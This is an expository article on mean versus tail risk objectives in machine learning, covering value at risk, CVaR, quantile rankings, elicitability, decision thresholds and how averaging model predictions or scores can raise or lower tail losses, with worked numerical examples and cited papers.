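# Mean and tail objectives in machine learning: when averaging losses, predictions or scores makes the worst cases worse

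## What is averaged, and what a tail objective measures

A mean objective is a model's average loss over the cases it is applied to, where a loss is a number that is larger for worse outcomes. A tail objective depends on the worst outcomes. Examples are a high quantile of the losses and the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. Developers train and compare most models by the mean, but the model with the lowest average loss can have the worst rare failures, and an average of several models can do worse at a high quantile than any of them alone. Whether either happens depends on the quantity averaged and the measure of the tail.

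Developers usually train and test models using the average loss. *A Model-Based Method for Minimizing CVaR and Beyond* (Meng and Gower, 2023) calls minimising the expected loss the most common way to fit a model to data. The expected loss is the average over all the cases that could occur. Nobody can observe all of those cases, so developers minimise the average loss on the training data instead, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Practitioners also typically evaluate a finished model by its average loss on separate test data, according to *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails* (2020). Benchmark accuracy is also an average. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly has a mean loss of 0.1.

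### Averaging losses, predictions and scores

Training objectives and benchmark scores average one model's losses over many cases to produce a single number. A large loss on a rare case affects that number only in proportion to how often the case occurs.

An ensemble is a set of models whose outputs are combined, usually by averaging or voting. Averaging combines the models' predictions for each case before the loss is computed. Suppose three models forecast 10, 20 and 60 millimetres of rain for tomorrow, and the ensemble averages them to forecast 30. If 30 millimetres fall, the ensemble is exactly right, although every member missed by at least 10. If 60 millimetres fall, the ensemble misses by 30, although one member was exactly right. An ensemble therefore has its own loss distribution, which can't be calculated from its members' average losses alone.

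Developers often average the scores that judges and detectors produce, too. If three detectors rate the danger of a chatbot's answer from 0 to 1 and return 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.37. A filter that blocks answers with an average above 0.5 would let this one through, but a filter that used the highest score would block it. Averaging can also hide a warning in training, when a developer averages the scores of several reward models, which are models that score another model's outputs. Higher rewards are better, so the bad tail is the lower one. Scores only estimate how bad a case is, so a low average may mean that the case is harmless or that two low scores have pulled down the average despite a correct high one.

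All three kinds of averaging can occur in one system. A developer might train a language model to maximise its mean reward over many prompts, compute each reward as the mean of five reward models' scores, and average the output probabilities of several trained copies. Replacing the mean over prompts with a tail objective would not correct a reward that averaging the five scores had made misleading.

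### From the mean to the worst case

Two hypothetical models show how the measures differ. Model A has a loss of 1 in every case. Model B has a loss of 0.5 in 95% of cases and 6 in the other 5%. B's mean loss is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 6 = 0.775, which is lower than A's.

The 95% quantile is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below in at least 95% of cases, and other quantiles are defined the same way. Banks call such a quantile value at risk, or VaR. B's 90% quantile is 0.5, again lower than A's. Its 95% quantile is also 0.5, but every higher quantile is 6.

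Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share α of cases. Here α always means that share, so α = 0.05 corresponds to the 95% quantile. Among B's ten worst cases in a typical 100, five lose 6 and five lose 0.5, so its CVaR at α = 0.10 is their average, 3.25.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.775 |
| 90% quantile | 1 | 0.5 |
| 99% quantile | 1 | 6 |
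| CVaR, α = 0.10 | 1 | 3.25 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 1 | 6 |
| Worst case | 1 | 6 |

The mean and a tail measure can thus give different rankings, and so can two tail measures. The 90% quantile and the CVaR at α = 0.10 both concern the worst tenth of cases, but they rank A and B in opposite orders. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain that value at risk (the quantile) is the smallest loss among the worst cases, while CVaR, which they call expected shortfall, is the average loss among them. If B's rare loss were 600 instead of 6, its 90% quantile would still be 0.5, but its CVaR at α = 0.10 would be 300.25.

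Many papers define CVaR more simply, as the average of all losses at or above the quantile. This works when losses vary continuously, but it fails for B. All of B's losses are at least 0.5, its 90% quantile, so the formula returns the plain mean of 0.775, which is too low. Counting only the losses strictly above the quantile gives 6, which is too high. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, solved the problem by counting only the share of the cases exactly at the quantile that is needed to fill the tail. Half of B's worst tenth then comes from the losses of 0.5 and half from the losses of 6, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.25. This matters in machine learning because the losses on a finite test set never form a continuous distribution.

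*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) treats the mean, the quantile and CVaR as members of one family. Each is a risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution of losses into one number, and they differ in how they weight a model's losses when these are sorted from mildest to worst. The mean weights every position equally, a quantile puts all the weight on a single position, and CVaR spreads it evenly over only the worst share α. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. B's CVaR is 0.5 + 0.275/α for any α of at least 0.05, so it equals A's loss of 1 at α = 0.55. A is the better choice for someone who cares about any smaller share of worst cases.

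Worst-group loss is the highest average loss among groups defined in advance, such as the patients of different hospitals. B's worst-group loss depends on how its bad cases are distributed among the groups. If they are spread evenly over ten equally large groups, every group averages 0.775 and B does better than A in all of them. If they all fall into one group, half of that group's cases have a loss of 6 and the other half 0.5, so its average is 3.25, the same as the CVaR at α = 0.10. No group of that size could have a higher average, since this CVaR is the average over the worst tenth of all cases. It therefore gives an upper limit on the average loss of any such group without requiring predefined groups, but it does not identify who bears the losses.

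The original papers also call CVaR expected shortfall, average value at risk or superquantile. Acerbi and Tasche use α for the worst share, as here, but they measure profits, so their bad tail is the lower one. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) use α for the confidence level, so a 5% tail corresponds to α = 0.95.

### Origins in banking

These measures come from finance, where value at risk was the standard by the late 1990s. Acerbi and Tasche wrote that essentially all banks and regulators had adopted it as best practice. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues challenged it in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). They set out four properties that a sensible risk measure should have and called measures with all four "coherent". Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit that work with starting the axiomatic theory of risk measures.

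Three of the properties are hard to dispute. A position that cannot lose money should have no positive risk, doubling a position should double its risk, and adding a sure gain should lower the risk by the amount of the gain. The fourth, subadditivity, requires that the risk of two positions together not exceed the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk violates it. For example, suppose two independent loans each lose 100 with probability 4% and otherwise lose nothing. The 95% value at risk of each loan is 0, but the chance that at least one defaults is 7.84%, so the 95% value at risk of the pair is 100. CVaR at α = 0.05 is 80 for each loan and about 103 for the pair, which is below the sum of 160. David Heath, who co-wrote the 1999 paper, warned in a talk also titled *Coherent Measures of Risk* that using value at risk can discourage diversification.

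The coherence of CVaR, which includes subadditivity, does not by itself guarantee that averaging models lowers the tail loss. An ensemble resembles a diversified portfolio, but a portfolio's loss is the sum of the losses of its parts, whereas an ensemble averages predictions first and then incurs a loss on the result.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) made CVaR practical in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, which appeared in print in 2000. Their formula lets ordinary optimisation software minimise CVaR and obtain the value at risk as a by-product. They first tested it on a portfolio of the S&P 500 index, long-term US government bonds and small-company stocks, and modelled the returns as normally distributed. They had proved that, under this assumption and when the best portfolio only just meets the required return, minimising variance, value at risk or CVaR leads to the same portfolio,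 so they had a known answer to check against. The proof does not cover B's losses, which are far from normal because a small cluster of them lies far from the rest.

### Why machine learning took them up

The argument for borrowing these measures was that classical learning theory deals with the expected loss and does not control the risk of rare but disastrous events, which matter in finance, robotics and medicine (*Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk*, 2020). *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical treatment policy that works well on average over patients but leaves some individual with a worst-case outcome. Researchers have applied CVaR to problems including classification, reinforcement learning and fairness between groups.

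*A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) explains that a few huge losses can make the average too unstable to support firm guarantees, which had already given statisticians a reason to reduce the influence of such losses. Risk aversion is a reason to give them more weight. Both approaches are sometimes called "robust" learning, but a method designed for one can defeat the purpose of the other.

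Giving the tail more weight can also raise the average loss and make forecasts less calibrated. Löhr and colleagues work through a case with two possible outcomes whose true probabilities are 80% and 20%. They use the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability forecast for the outcome that occurs. A forecast of 80/20, which matches the true probabilities, has the lowest possible average loss, 0.50. But if only the part of a loss above 0.5 counts, as it does in minimising CVaR with that threshold, the best forecast is about 61/39. The larger of the two possible losses falls from 1.61 to 0.93, while the average rises to 0.59. The new forecast is also no longer calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match observed frequencies. A user who takes the 39% as the true chance of the rarer outcome will overestimate that chance almost twofold.

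### The kinds of evidence

A proof can show what must happen under stated assumptions, and a single example such as A and B can prove that something is possible. Neither shows how often real models behave like B.

Controlled experiments with classifiers and language models come closer to answering that question. A researcher can train two models with the same data and architecture, changing only the objective or how outputs are combined, and attribute the difference in the tail to that change. The result holds for the datasets, groups and model sizes tested, but may not carry over to others.

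Every such experiment must also measure the tail from a limited number of tests. The worst 1% of 1,000 test cases is ten cases, so a few unusual ones can decide which model looks safer. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 cases has about a 1% chance of appearing in those 1,000 tests. Statistical work on rare failures identifies limits on what a developer can conclude from tests that found no failures, and on how far they can extrapolate from common failures to rarer ones.

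Operational weather forecasting provides long series of real extremes with measurements of what happened, which most laboratory tests lack. But forecasting systems differ in their data, resolution and design as well as in their training objective. Comparing their forecasts with the measurements can show that models trained on average error miss record heat or wind, but further comparisons are needed to show that the averaging caused the misses.

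## When the mean and the tail rank models differently

The mean and the 99% quantile rank models A and B in opposite orders. Whether this reversal can happen depends on the shapes of the models' loss distributions, and for some kinds of loss it is impossible.

### Dominance and crossing

The quantile curve Q(u) plots a model's losses in order, from the mildest at u = 0 to the worst at u = 1. Its height at u = 0.95 is the 95% quantile. The mean is the curve's average height, and CVaR is its average height from u = 1 − α to u = 1.

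One model has first-order stochastic dominance over another if its curve is lower at some positions and higher at none. The mean and the tail then can't rank the two models in opposite orders, because a curve that is never higher can't have a higher average over any range of positions. The dominant model's mean, quantiles, CVaR and worst case are all at least as good as the other model's.

The mean and a quantile can therefore rank two models differently only if the two curves cross. If one model has a lower mean than another but a higher 95% quantile, its curve is higher at u = 0.95 and must be lower somewhere else, since otherwise its mean would be at least as high. For example, B's curve stays at 0.5 up to u = 0.95 and then jumps to 6, crossing A's flat line at 1.

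Two models' curves can cross without the mean and the bad tail ranking the models differently. For example, the curve of a model that loses nothing in half of cases and 3 in the other half crosses A's at the median. That model is better than A only below the median, and A has the lower mean (1 against 1.5), lower high quantiles and lower CVaR at every α.

If the curves cross once and the model with the lower mean has the higher curve beyond the crossing, both the quantile ranking and the CVaR ranking flip, but CVaR flips at a lower level. When the tail begins at the crossing, the model with the lower mean is worse at every position in the tail, so its CVaR is still higher. The two CVaRs become equal only when the tail also includes enough milder cases, where that model is better. For A and B, the quantile ranking flips at the 95% level and the CVaR ranking at the 45% level, or α = 0.55.

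Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, use this flip as a diagnostic. Their "first CVaR crossing point" is the first tail share at which the option with the lowest expected loss stops having the lowest CVaR. Their fictitious example compares publicly funding a vaccine with keeping the status quo of doctor visits and over-the-counter drugs. The status quo had a slightly lower expected loss, but its losses were more spread out and its tail was worse. Watson and Holmes took the small gap between the means as a sign that modest errors in the model could reverse the choice.

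### Losses that differ only in location and scale

Suppose two models' loss distributions have the same shape and differ only in their mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each model's loss then equals μ + σZ, where Z is a standardised random variable with the same distribution for both models. The quantile at any level is μ + zσ, where z is the quantile of Z at that level.

Let model C have the lower mean and the larger spread, and model D the higher mean and the smaller spread. C's quantile is higher than D's when μC + zσC > μD + zσD. Rearranging gives z > z*, where

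z* = (μD − μC)/(σC − σD).

If the losses are normally distributed with μC = 1, σC = 1, μD = 1.3 and σD = 0.7, then z* = 0.3/0.3 = 1. A standard normal variable is below 1 about 84% of the time, so C has the lower quantile below about the 84% level and D has the lower one above it.

CVaR has the same form, μ + mσ, where m is the average of Z over its worst share α, so the CVaR ranking flips where m = 1. For a normal variable, m is the density of Z at the quantile that cuts off this worst share, divided by α. It equals 1 at α ≈ 0.38, or about the 62% level.

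| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 80% quantile | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| 90% quantile | 2.28 | 2.20 |
| 99% quantile | 3.33 | 2.93 |
| CVaR, α = 0.50 | 1.80 | 1.86 |
| CVaR, α = 0.10 | 2.75 | 2.53 |

The exact shape of the loss distribution makes little difference in this example. If the losses followed an exponential distribution with the same means and standard deviations, the rankings would flip at about the 86% and 63% levels.

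The size of the gap between the means matters more. If D's mean were 1.9, z* would be 3, and C would have the lower quantile at every level up to 99.87%. A test set of 300 cases would usually contain none above that level. If the model with the lower mean also has the smaller spread, z* is negative, and that model has the lower quantile at every level above the median.

Real loss distributions often differ in shape as well. If one model has a small cluster of severe failures that the other lacks, z* no longer gives the crossing point.

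### Zero-one losses

Benchmark accuracy uses a zero-one loss: 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let e be the error rate of a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input. The worst share α of cases contains errors first. If e is below α, errors make up a fraction e/α of the tail and correct answers make up the rest, so the CVaR is e/α. If e is at least α, the tail consists entirely of errors and the CVaR is 1. Together,

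CVaR = min{1, e/α}.

This CVaR never falls as the error rate e rises, so the classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Boosted CVaR Classification* and concluded that CVaR training can't improve on ERM for deterministic classifiers judged in this way. They also showed that if the lowest achievable error rate is below α, exactly the same classifiers minimise both error rate and CVaR. Otherwise, every classifier has a CVaR of 1. At α = 0.05, for instance, classifiers with error rates of 6% and 30% both have a CVaR of 1.

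Dominance explains why. For a classifier with error rate e, the quantile curve of the zero-one loss is 0 up to u = 1 − e and 1 after that, so two such curves can't cross, and the classifier with fewer errors dominates.

Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved the corresponding result for distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set. Their set contains every distribution within a fixed distance of the training distribution, as measured by an f-divergence. The worst distribution shifts probability from the classifier's correct answers to its errors. Zero-one loss counts every error equally, so the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate and the size of the set, and it never falls as the ordinary rate rises. A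 developer who uses the worst-case error rate to choose a setting such as regularisation strength will therefore choose the one with the lowest ordinary error rate on the training distribution.

The same argument applies to a single binary reward, such as 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing it. If the model passes with probability p, its lower-tail CVaR, the average reward over the worst share α of outcomes, is max{0, 1 − (1 − p)/α}. This never falls as p rises, so maximising the mean reward also maximises CVaR.

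The result can fail for a sum of binary rewards. Suppose each task has two tests. One model always passes exactly one of them, while another passes both in 60% of tasks and neither in the other 40%. The second model has the higher mean reward, 1.2 compared with 1, but over its worst 40% of tasks it averages 0, while the first still averages 1. Randomised classifiers are also an exception, because their expected loss on a case can lie between 0 and 1.

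The result also doesn't cover worst-group loss, which depends on which groups the errors fall on as well as how many there are. Suppose one classifier has a 5% error rate, with all its errors in one of ten equally large groups, and a second has a 6% error rate spread evenly across the groups. The first has a lower CVaR than the second at every α above 0.05 and ties with it at all other α, but its worst-group error rate is 50%, compared with 6% for the second.

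### Criterion collapse and its limits

Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, extended these results to many other objectives. "Criterion collapse" means that optimising one objective automatically optimises another. For a loss L that is either 0 or 1, the expected value of any function f(L) is

f(0) + e × (f(1) − f(0)).

The distribution of the zero-one loss depends on the classifier only through its error rate, so squaring the loss or raising it to a high power can't change which classifier is best. Holland proved that minimising the error rate also minimises every quantile of the zero-one loss and a broad class of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) objectives. The same holds for the tilted risk, (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)] with γ > 0, which gives large losses exponentially more weight.

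But developers rarely train on the zero-one loss, because it is discontinuous and hard to optimise. They use a surrogate such as the log-loss, which can take many values, so the quantile curves of two classifiers can cross again. Holland gives an example with only two available classifiers, which always give opposite answers. Suppose one is right by a moderate margin on 96% of cases and confidently wrong on the other 4%, which are outliers. With the outliers placed as in Holland's illustration, the losses are as follows.

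| Measure | Right on 96% of cases | Right on 4% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 4% | 96% |
| Log-loss on ordinary cases | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Log-loss on outliers | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Mean log-loss | 0.28 | 2.04 |
| CVaR of log-loss, α = 0.05 | 3.24 | 2.13 |

Minimising the CVaR of the log-loss would select the classifier that is wrong 96% of the time. Its mistakes are common but mild by the log-loss, and the tail objective does not account for how common they are. So a tail objective on a surrogate loss can make the zero-one loss worse by every measure.

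Collapse can return if the model is flexible enough. Holland proved that if the model can represent any scoring function, minimising the tilted risk of a standard surrogate also minimises the error rate. The proof covers only two-class problems with margin losses, which depend on how far a score lies on the correct side of the boundary. It also requires an objective that responds to changes in every loss, which excludes CVaR because small changes in losses below the quantile leave it unchanged. Tilted training has been reported to help when some classes are rare. Holland reconciles this with the theorem by noting that real networks have limited capacity and that training rarely finds the exact optimum.

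Holland also trained image classifiers from scratch on four standard datasets and chose each method's settings by accuracy on validation data. In all five trials on every dataset, the best tilt was zero, which is ordinary ERM. The best CVaR settings averaged over the worst 54% to 86% of cases, depending on the dataset, and test accuracy was essentially the same across methods. Since validation accuracy is a mean, these experiments don't show whether a stronger tail objective would have reduced the worst log-losses.

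### The statistic that a training loss targets

The loss function also determines what a model forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. A loss elicits a statistic if reporting that statistic is the only way to minimise the expected loss.

The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the outcome. This is because expected squared error equals the variance of the outcome, which the forecast doesn't affect, plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean. For a model that sees input data, the best forecast is the conditional mean, which is the average outcome given those data. Weather models trained on squared error are therefore trained to predict the conditional mean, even when the outcome could be extreme.

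The pinball loss at level τ elicits the τ quantile, meaning that forecasting this quantile minimizes the expected loss. The loss is τ for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 1 − τ for each unit by which it falls short. Raising the forecast slightly therefore reduces the loss by τ per unit when the outcome is above the forecast and increases it by 1 − τ per unit when the outcome is below. These changes balance on average when the outcome is below the forecast with probability τ, which makes the forecast the τ quantile.

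*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) lists these pairs and adds that absolute error elicits the median. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) identifies all the losses that suit each target. For the mean they are the Bregman functions, which include squared error, and for a quantile they are the generalised piecewise linear functions, which include the pinball loss.

The choice between the mean and a tail quantile can matter a lot. Suppose tomorrow's rainfall will be 10 millimetres with probability 90% and 110 millimetres with probability 10%. The mean is 20 millimetres, and the 95% quantile is 110.

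| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected pinball loss, τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 900 | 9.0 |
| 110 mm | 9,000 | 4.5 |

Squared error makes the forecast of 20 look ten times better, but someone building a flood barrier may need the forecast of 110. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) warns that evaluating forecasts with a score that doesn't match their target can lead to "grossly misguided conclusions".

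No loss function elicits CVaR on its own. If one forecast minimises the expected loss under two distributions, it also does so under any mixture of them, because the mixture's expected loss is a weighted average of the two. A statistic that some loss elicits must therefore keep its value when two distributions that share it are mixed, but CVaR can change. At α = 0.5, an outcome that is always 1 has a CVaR of 1, and so does an outcome that is 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Their equal mixture has a CVaR of 1.25. This makes it harder to train a model to forecast CVaR with a single loss, but developers can still minimise the CVaR of a model's losses with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.

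Replacing the mean with CVaR while keeping the same loss also changes the target. In Löhr and colleagues' example, it moved the best forecast from 80/20 to about 61/39. Liu and Zhu (2022), in *Newsvendor Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimisation*, review a problem where both targets have simple formulas. A shop must order newspapers before it knows the demand. If each missed sale costs U and each unsold copy costs E, the order with the highest expected profit is the U/(E + U) quantile of demand. If the shop buys papers at 4, sells them at 10 and gets nothing for unsold copies, U is 6 and E is 4. It should then order the 60% quantile, which is 60 copies if demand is spread evenly between 0 and 100.

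If missed sales carry no penalty beyond the lost profit, the worst days are those with the lowest demand. To minimise CVaR, the shop applies the same rule to only the worst share α of days, which gives the αU/(E + U) quantile. At α = 0.05 this is the 3% quantile, or 3 copies. Average profit falls from 180 a day to about 18, while the average over the worst 5% of days improves from a loss of 215 to a profit of 9.

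### Decision thresholds and cost ratios

The mean and tail objectives can also lead to the same decision, even when the losses are far from binary. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) derives the condition under which this happens for a classifier that flags every case scoring above a threshold.

Let K be the loss from a false alarm and L the loss from a missed case, and let p be the probability that a patient exactly at the threshold has the disease. The expected loss is (1 − p)K if the patient is flagged and pL if not. These are equal at p = K/(K + L), so the best threshold depends only on the ratio K/L.

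The costs K and L can vary between scenarios, such as normal operation and an epidemic. The threshold that minimises the mean depends on the average K and L over all scenarios, while the threshold that minimises CVaR depends on their averages over the worst share α of scenarios. The two thresholds are equal if and only if the ratio of average K to average L is the same in the tail as over all scenarios. This holds whenever a bad scenario multiplies both costs by the same factor.

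For example, suppose a false alarm always has a loss of 1, while a missed case has a loss of 9 in 90% of scenarios and 99 in the other 10%. The average loss from a missed case is 18, so minimising the mean puts the threshold at a disease probability of 1/19, or about 5.3%. Minimising CVaR at α = 0.10 puts it at 1/100, or 1%. If the severe scenarios instead raised both losses tenfold, to 10 and 90, both objectives would give a threshold of 10%.

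Concentrating on a smaller tail can raise the threshold or lower it. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki describe a hospital whose threshold might rise at first, because false alarms do serious harm when supplies are scarce. It might then fall sharply as the tail narrows to epidemics, in which missed cases do serious harm.

In their mammography case study, choosing the threshold by accuracy instead of CVaR raised the CVaR by 77% in screening and by 297% in diagnostic use. These figures come from modelled costs and claims, not observed payouts. They also overstate the difference between mean and tail objectives, because accuracy gives a false alarm and a missed cancer equal weight. The threshold that minimised expected cost lay between the accuracy and CVaR thresholds, so weighting errors by their cost would close part of the gap even without a tail objective.

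### The case for the mean

Under expected-utility theory, the best choice minimises the mean loss if the loss already measures how bad each outcome is. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived this rule from axioms of rational choice, and Watson and Holmes describe it as a foundation of Bayesian statistics. The loss function should therefore include any aversion to large losses. If losing 10 million is more than ten times as bad as losing 1 million, the function should assign it a value more than ten times as large. Applying CVaR to such a loss would count the aversion twice.

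Averaging over many cases also favors the model with the lower mean. Averaging over n independent cases divides the standard deviation by √n and leaves the mean unchanged, so z* for the average losses of C and D rises from 1 to √n. With nine cases, z* is 3, and C has the lower quantile up to the 99.87% level. With 25 cases, C has the lower quantile up to a level above 99.9999%. A company that handles thousands of small, independent cases has little reason to accept D's higher mean loss in exchange for its smaller spread.

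Watson and Holmes object that Savage's rule requires a perfectly specified probability model, and they quote his admission that an "aura of vagueness" surrounds many such judgements. The losses can also be wrong. A developer who trains a cancer detector for accuracy gives a missed cancer the same loss as a false alarm. The developer could correct the losses and still minimize the mean, but that requires knowing how bad the rare outcomes are.

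Watson and Holmes also reject the opposite extreme, the minimax rule, which considers only the worst possible outcome and ignores all evidence about how plausible that outcome is. CVaR is less extreme, but it still depends on the model, so a CVaR calculated from wrong tail probabilities will also be wrong.

Repetition gives less protection when failures are correlated. If every pair of a model's losses has correlation 0.25, the standard deviation of the average never falls below half that of a single case. For C and D, z* then never exceeds 2, so D remains better beyond the 97.7% level however many cases there are. Copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once, and Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki point out that using one fixed decision rule in many places concentrates tail risk.

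Losses also don't average out if one of them ends the sequence. A firm with a 1% chance of bankruptcy each month has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 months, and once it fails, it can't use later profits to recover. Expected-utility theory can allow for this by giving bankruptcy a large enough loss, but an average of monthly profits leaves it out.

An objection based on a duty to the worst-off is different because it applies even if the probabilities and losses are correct. Minimising the mean allows small benefits to many people to outweigh severe harm to a few. Zhai and colleagues justify tail objectives partly on the grounds that ordinary models often neglect some demographic groups. Giving severe outcomes larger losses only partly addresses this concern, since moderate errors may keep falling on the same people. The mean loss per decision is the same whether 100 patients each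 receive one wrong result or ten patients each receive ten. A developer has to add up each patient's losses before comparing patients to distinguish these cases.

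## When averaging predictions raises or lowers tail loss

For many common losses and tail measures, a two-step proof shows that an ensemble's tail loss is never higher than the average of its members' tail losses. The proof fails for quantiles and nonconvex losses, and it gives no useful bound when the expected loss is infinite.

### The convexity guarantee

A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction never exceeds the average loss of the separate predictions. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) lists squared error, absolute error, log-loss and the Brier score (the squared error of a probability forecast) among its examples.

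Suppose again that three models forecast 10, 20 and 60 millimetres of rain, and that 60 fall. Their squared errors are 2,500, 1,600 and 0, which average 1,367, while the ensemble's forecast of 30 has a squared error of 900. Their absolute errors are 50, 40 and 0, which average 30, the same as the ensemble's absolute error. Averaging the forecasts doesn't improve absolute error here because no forecast was too high, so no errors cancelled.

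The risk measure must be monotone and convex. It is monotone if raising the loss in some cases never lowers the risk, and convex if the risk of a case-by-case average of several models' losses never exceeds the average of their separate risks. CVaR has both properties. Its convexity follows from subadditivity and the rule that doubling every loss doubles the risk.

Let L₁ to L_K be the losses of K members, L_E the loss of the ensemble and ρ the risk measure. The proof has two steps:

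1. The loss is convex, so in every case L_E is at most (L₁ + … + L_K)/K. Because ρ is monotone, ρ(L_E) ≤ ρ((L₁ + … + L_K)/K).
2. Because ρ is convex, ρ((L₁ + … + L_K)/K) ≤ (ρ(L₁) + … + ρ(L_K))/K.

The same proof works for the mean, the worst case, the worst-group loss and the worst-case expected loss that DRO minimises, because all four are monotone and convex.

The limit is an average over the members, so an ensemble can still be much worse than its best member. Suppose two models are right in the same 95% of cases, and in the remaining 5% their forecasts are too low, by 1 for the first model and 9 for the second. Under absolute error, their CVaRs at α = 0.05 are 1 and 9. The ensemble's forecasts are too low by 5 in those cases, so its CVaR is 5. A developer who knows which model is better should use it alone. The limit is more useful to a developer who doesn't know, because it compares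 the ensemble with a member picked at random.

### Adding more members

Mattei and Garreau showed that, for a convex loss, the expected loss of an ensemble of K + 1 models is never higher than that of an ensemble of K, provided that the models are exchangeable. Models are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, so there is no reason to expect one to be better than another.

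The proof uses the fact that an average of K predictions is also the average of the K smaller ensembles that each leave out one member. With forecasts of 10, 20 and 60 millimetres, the three possible pairs average 15, 35 and 40. The mean of these is 30, the same as the mean of all three forecasts. If 60 millimetres fall, the pairs have squared errors of 2,025, 625 and 400, or 1,017 on average, compared with 900 for all three forecasts together. Removing a random member therefore raises the loss on average. If the members are exchangeable, every pair has the same expected loss, so it doesn't matter which member the developer removes.

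This result extends to tail loss because the theorem holds for any convex function of the predictions, and the CVaR of a convex loss over a fixed test set is a convex function of all the predictions on that set together. Adding exchangeable members to the ensemble therefore never raises the expected CVaR over training randomness either.

The gain from each added model shrinks quickly. Suppose a model's prediction for a given case has variance σ² across training runs, and any two models' predictions have correlation r. In an average of K models, this variation adds σ²(r + (1 − r)/K) to the expected squared error. With σ² = 1 and r = 0.5, it adds 1 for one model, 0.75 for two and 0.55 for ten, and it never adds less than 0.5. The Kth model lowers the expected squared error by (1 − r)σ²/(K(K − 1)). Mattei and Garreau proved that a similar minimum gain holds for every strongly convex loss, meaning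 one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

They also showed why exchangeability matters. Suppose an ensemble has two independent members and the developer adds an exact copy of the first. All three models are equally good on their own, but the first now has two thirds of the weight. The variation between training runs then adds 5σ²/9 to the expected squared error, up from σ²/2 for the original pair.

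### How averaging can raise a quantile

Quantiles are monotone but not convex, so the second step of the proof fails for them. Suppose two predictors each forecast 1 too high in 4% of cases, independently of each other, and are exactly right otherwise. The 95% quantile of each predictor's absolute loss is 0. Their average is wrong whenever either one is, which happens in 7.84% of cases, as with the two loans described earlier. It is off by 0.5 in 7.68% of cases and by 1 in the other 0.16%, so the 95% quantile of its loss is 0.5.

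| Measure | Each predictor | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 95% quantile | 0 | 0.5 |
| 99% quantile | 1 | 0.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.516 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1 |

Averaging makes most errors half as large but almost twice as frequent, so the mean stays the same. CVaR falls because the worst 5% of cases now consist mostly of errors of 0.5. The 95% quantile rises because averaging increases the share of cases with errors from just under 5% to more than 5%.

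In this example, averaging raises only the loss quantiles between about the 92.2% and 96% levels, and lowers those between 96% and 99.84%. A developer who reported only the 95% quantile would therefore conclude that averaging had made the tail worse, but would conclude that it had improved the tail if they reported only the 99% quantile.

Adding more members doesn't bring the 95% quantile back to zero, its value for a single predictor. With ten independent predictors of this kind, the average has a 95% quantile of 0.2. As their number grows, the ensemble's error approaches 0.04 in every case, and so does its 95% quantile.

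Correlated failures change the result. If two such predictors are wrong together in at least 3% of all cases, or three quarters of each one's errors, then at least one of them is wrong in no more than 5% of cases. The 95% quantile of their average's loss is therefore 0. But CVaR improves less, because both predictors miss by 1 in more of the worst cases. If they always failed together, averaging would have no effect.

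The shape of the loss distribution also matters. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews the result that if several losses are jointly normal, any quantile of their sum at or above the median is at most the sum of their separate quantiles at the same level. Averaging such losses therefore can't cause the reversal. Models that are usually right and occasionally very wrong have losses much more like those in the two-predictor example.

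### Losses with an infinite mean

Averaging can raise some quantiles of the loss even when expected losses are finite, but it can raise every quantile only when they are infinite. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, for which the probability of a loss above x is x^(−a) for x ≥ 1. The tail index a controls how quickly larger losses become rarer, and the mean is infinite if a is at most 1.

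Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that an average of independent losses from one such distribution has a higher quantile at every level than a single loss. In the terms used earlier, the single loss first-order stochastically dominates the average.

The case a = 1 shows how this happens. A single loss exceeds 10 with probability 10%. The average of two losses exceeds 10 whenever either loss exceeds 19, because the other is at least 1. This happens with probability 1 − (18/19)², or about 10.2%, which is already above 10%. The average can also exceed 10 when both losses are moderately large, such as 12 and 13, which brings the total probability to 11.5%. The 2022 proof splits the possibilities in a similar way for any pair of weights and any level, then extends the result to more losses one at a time.

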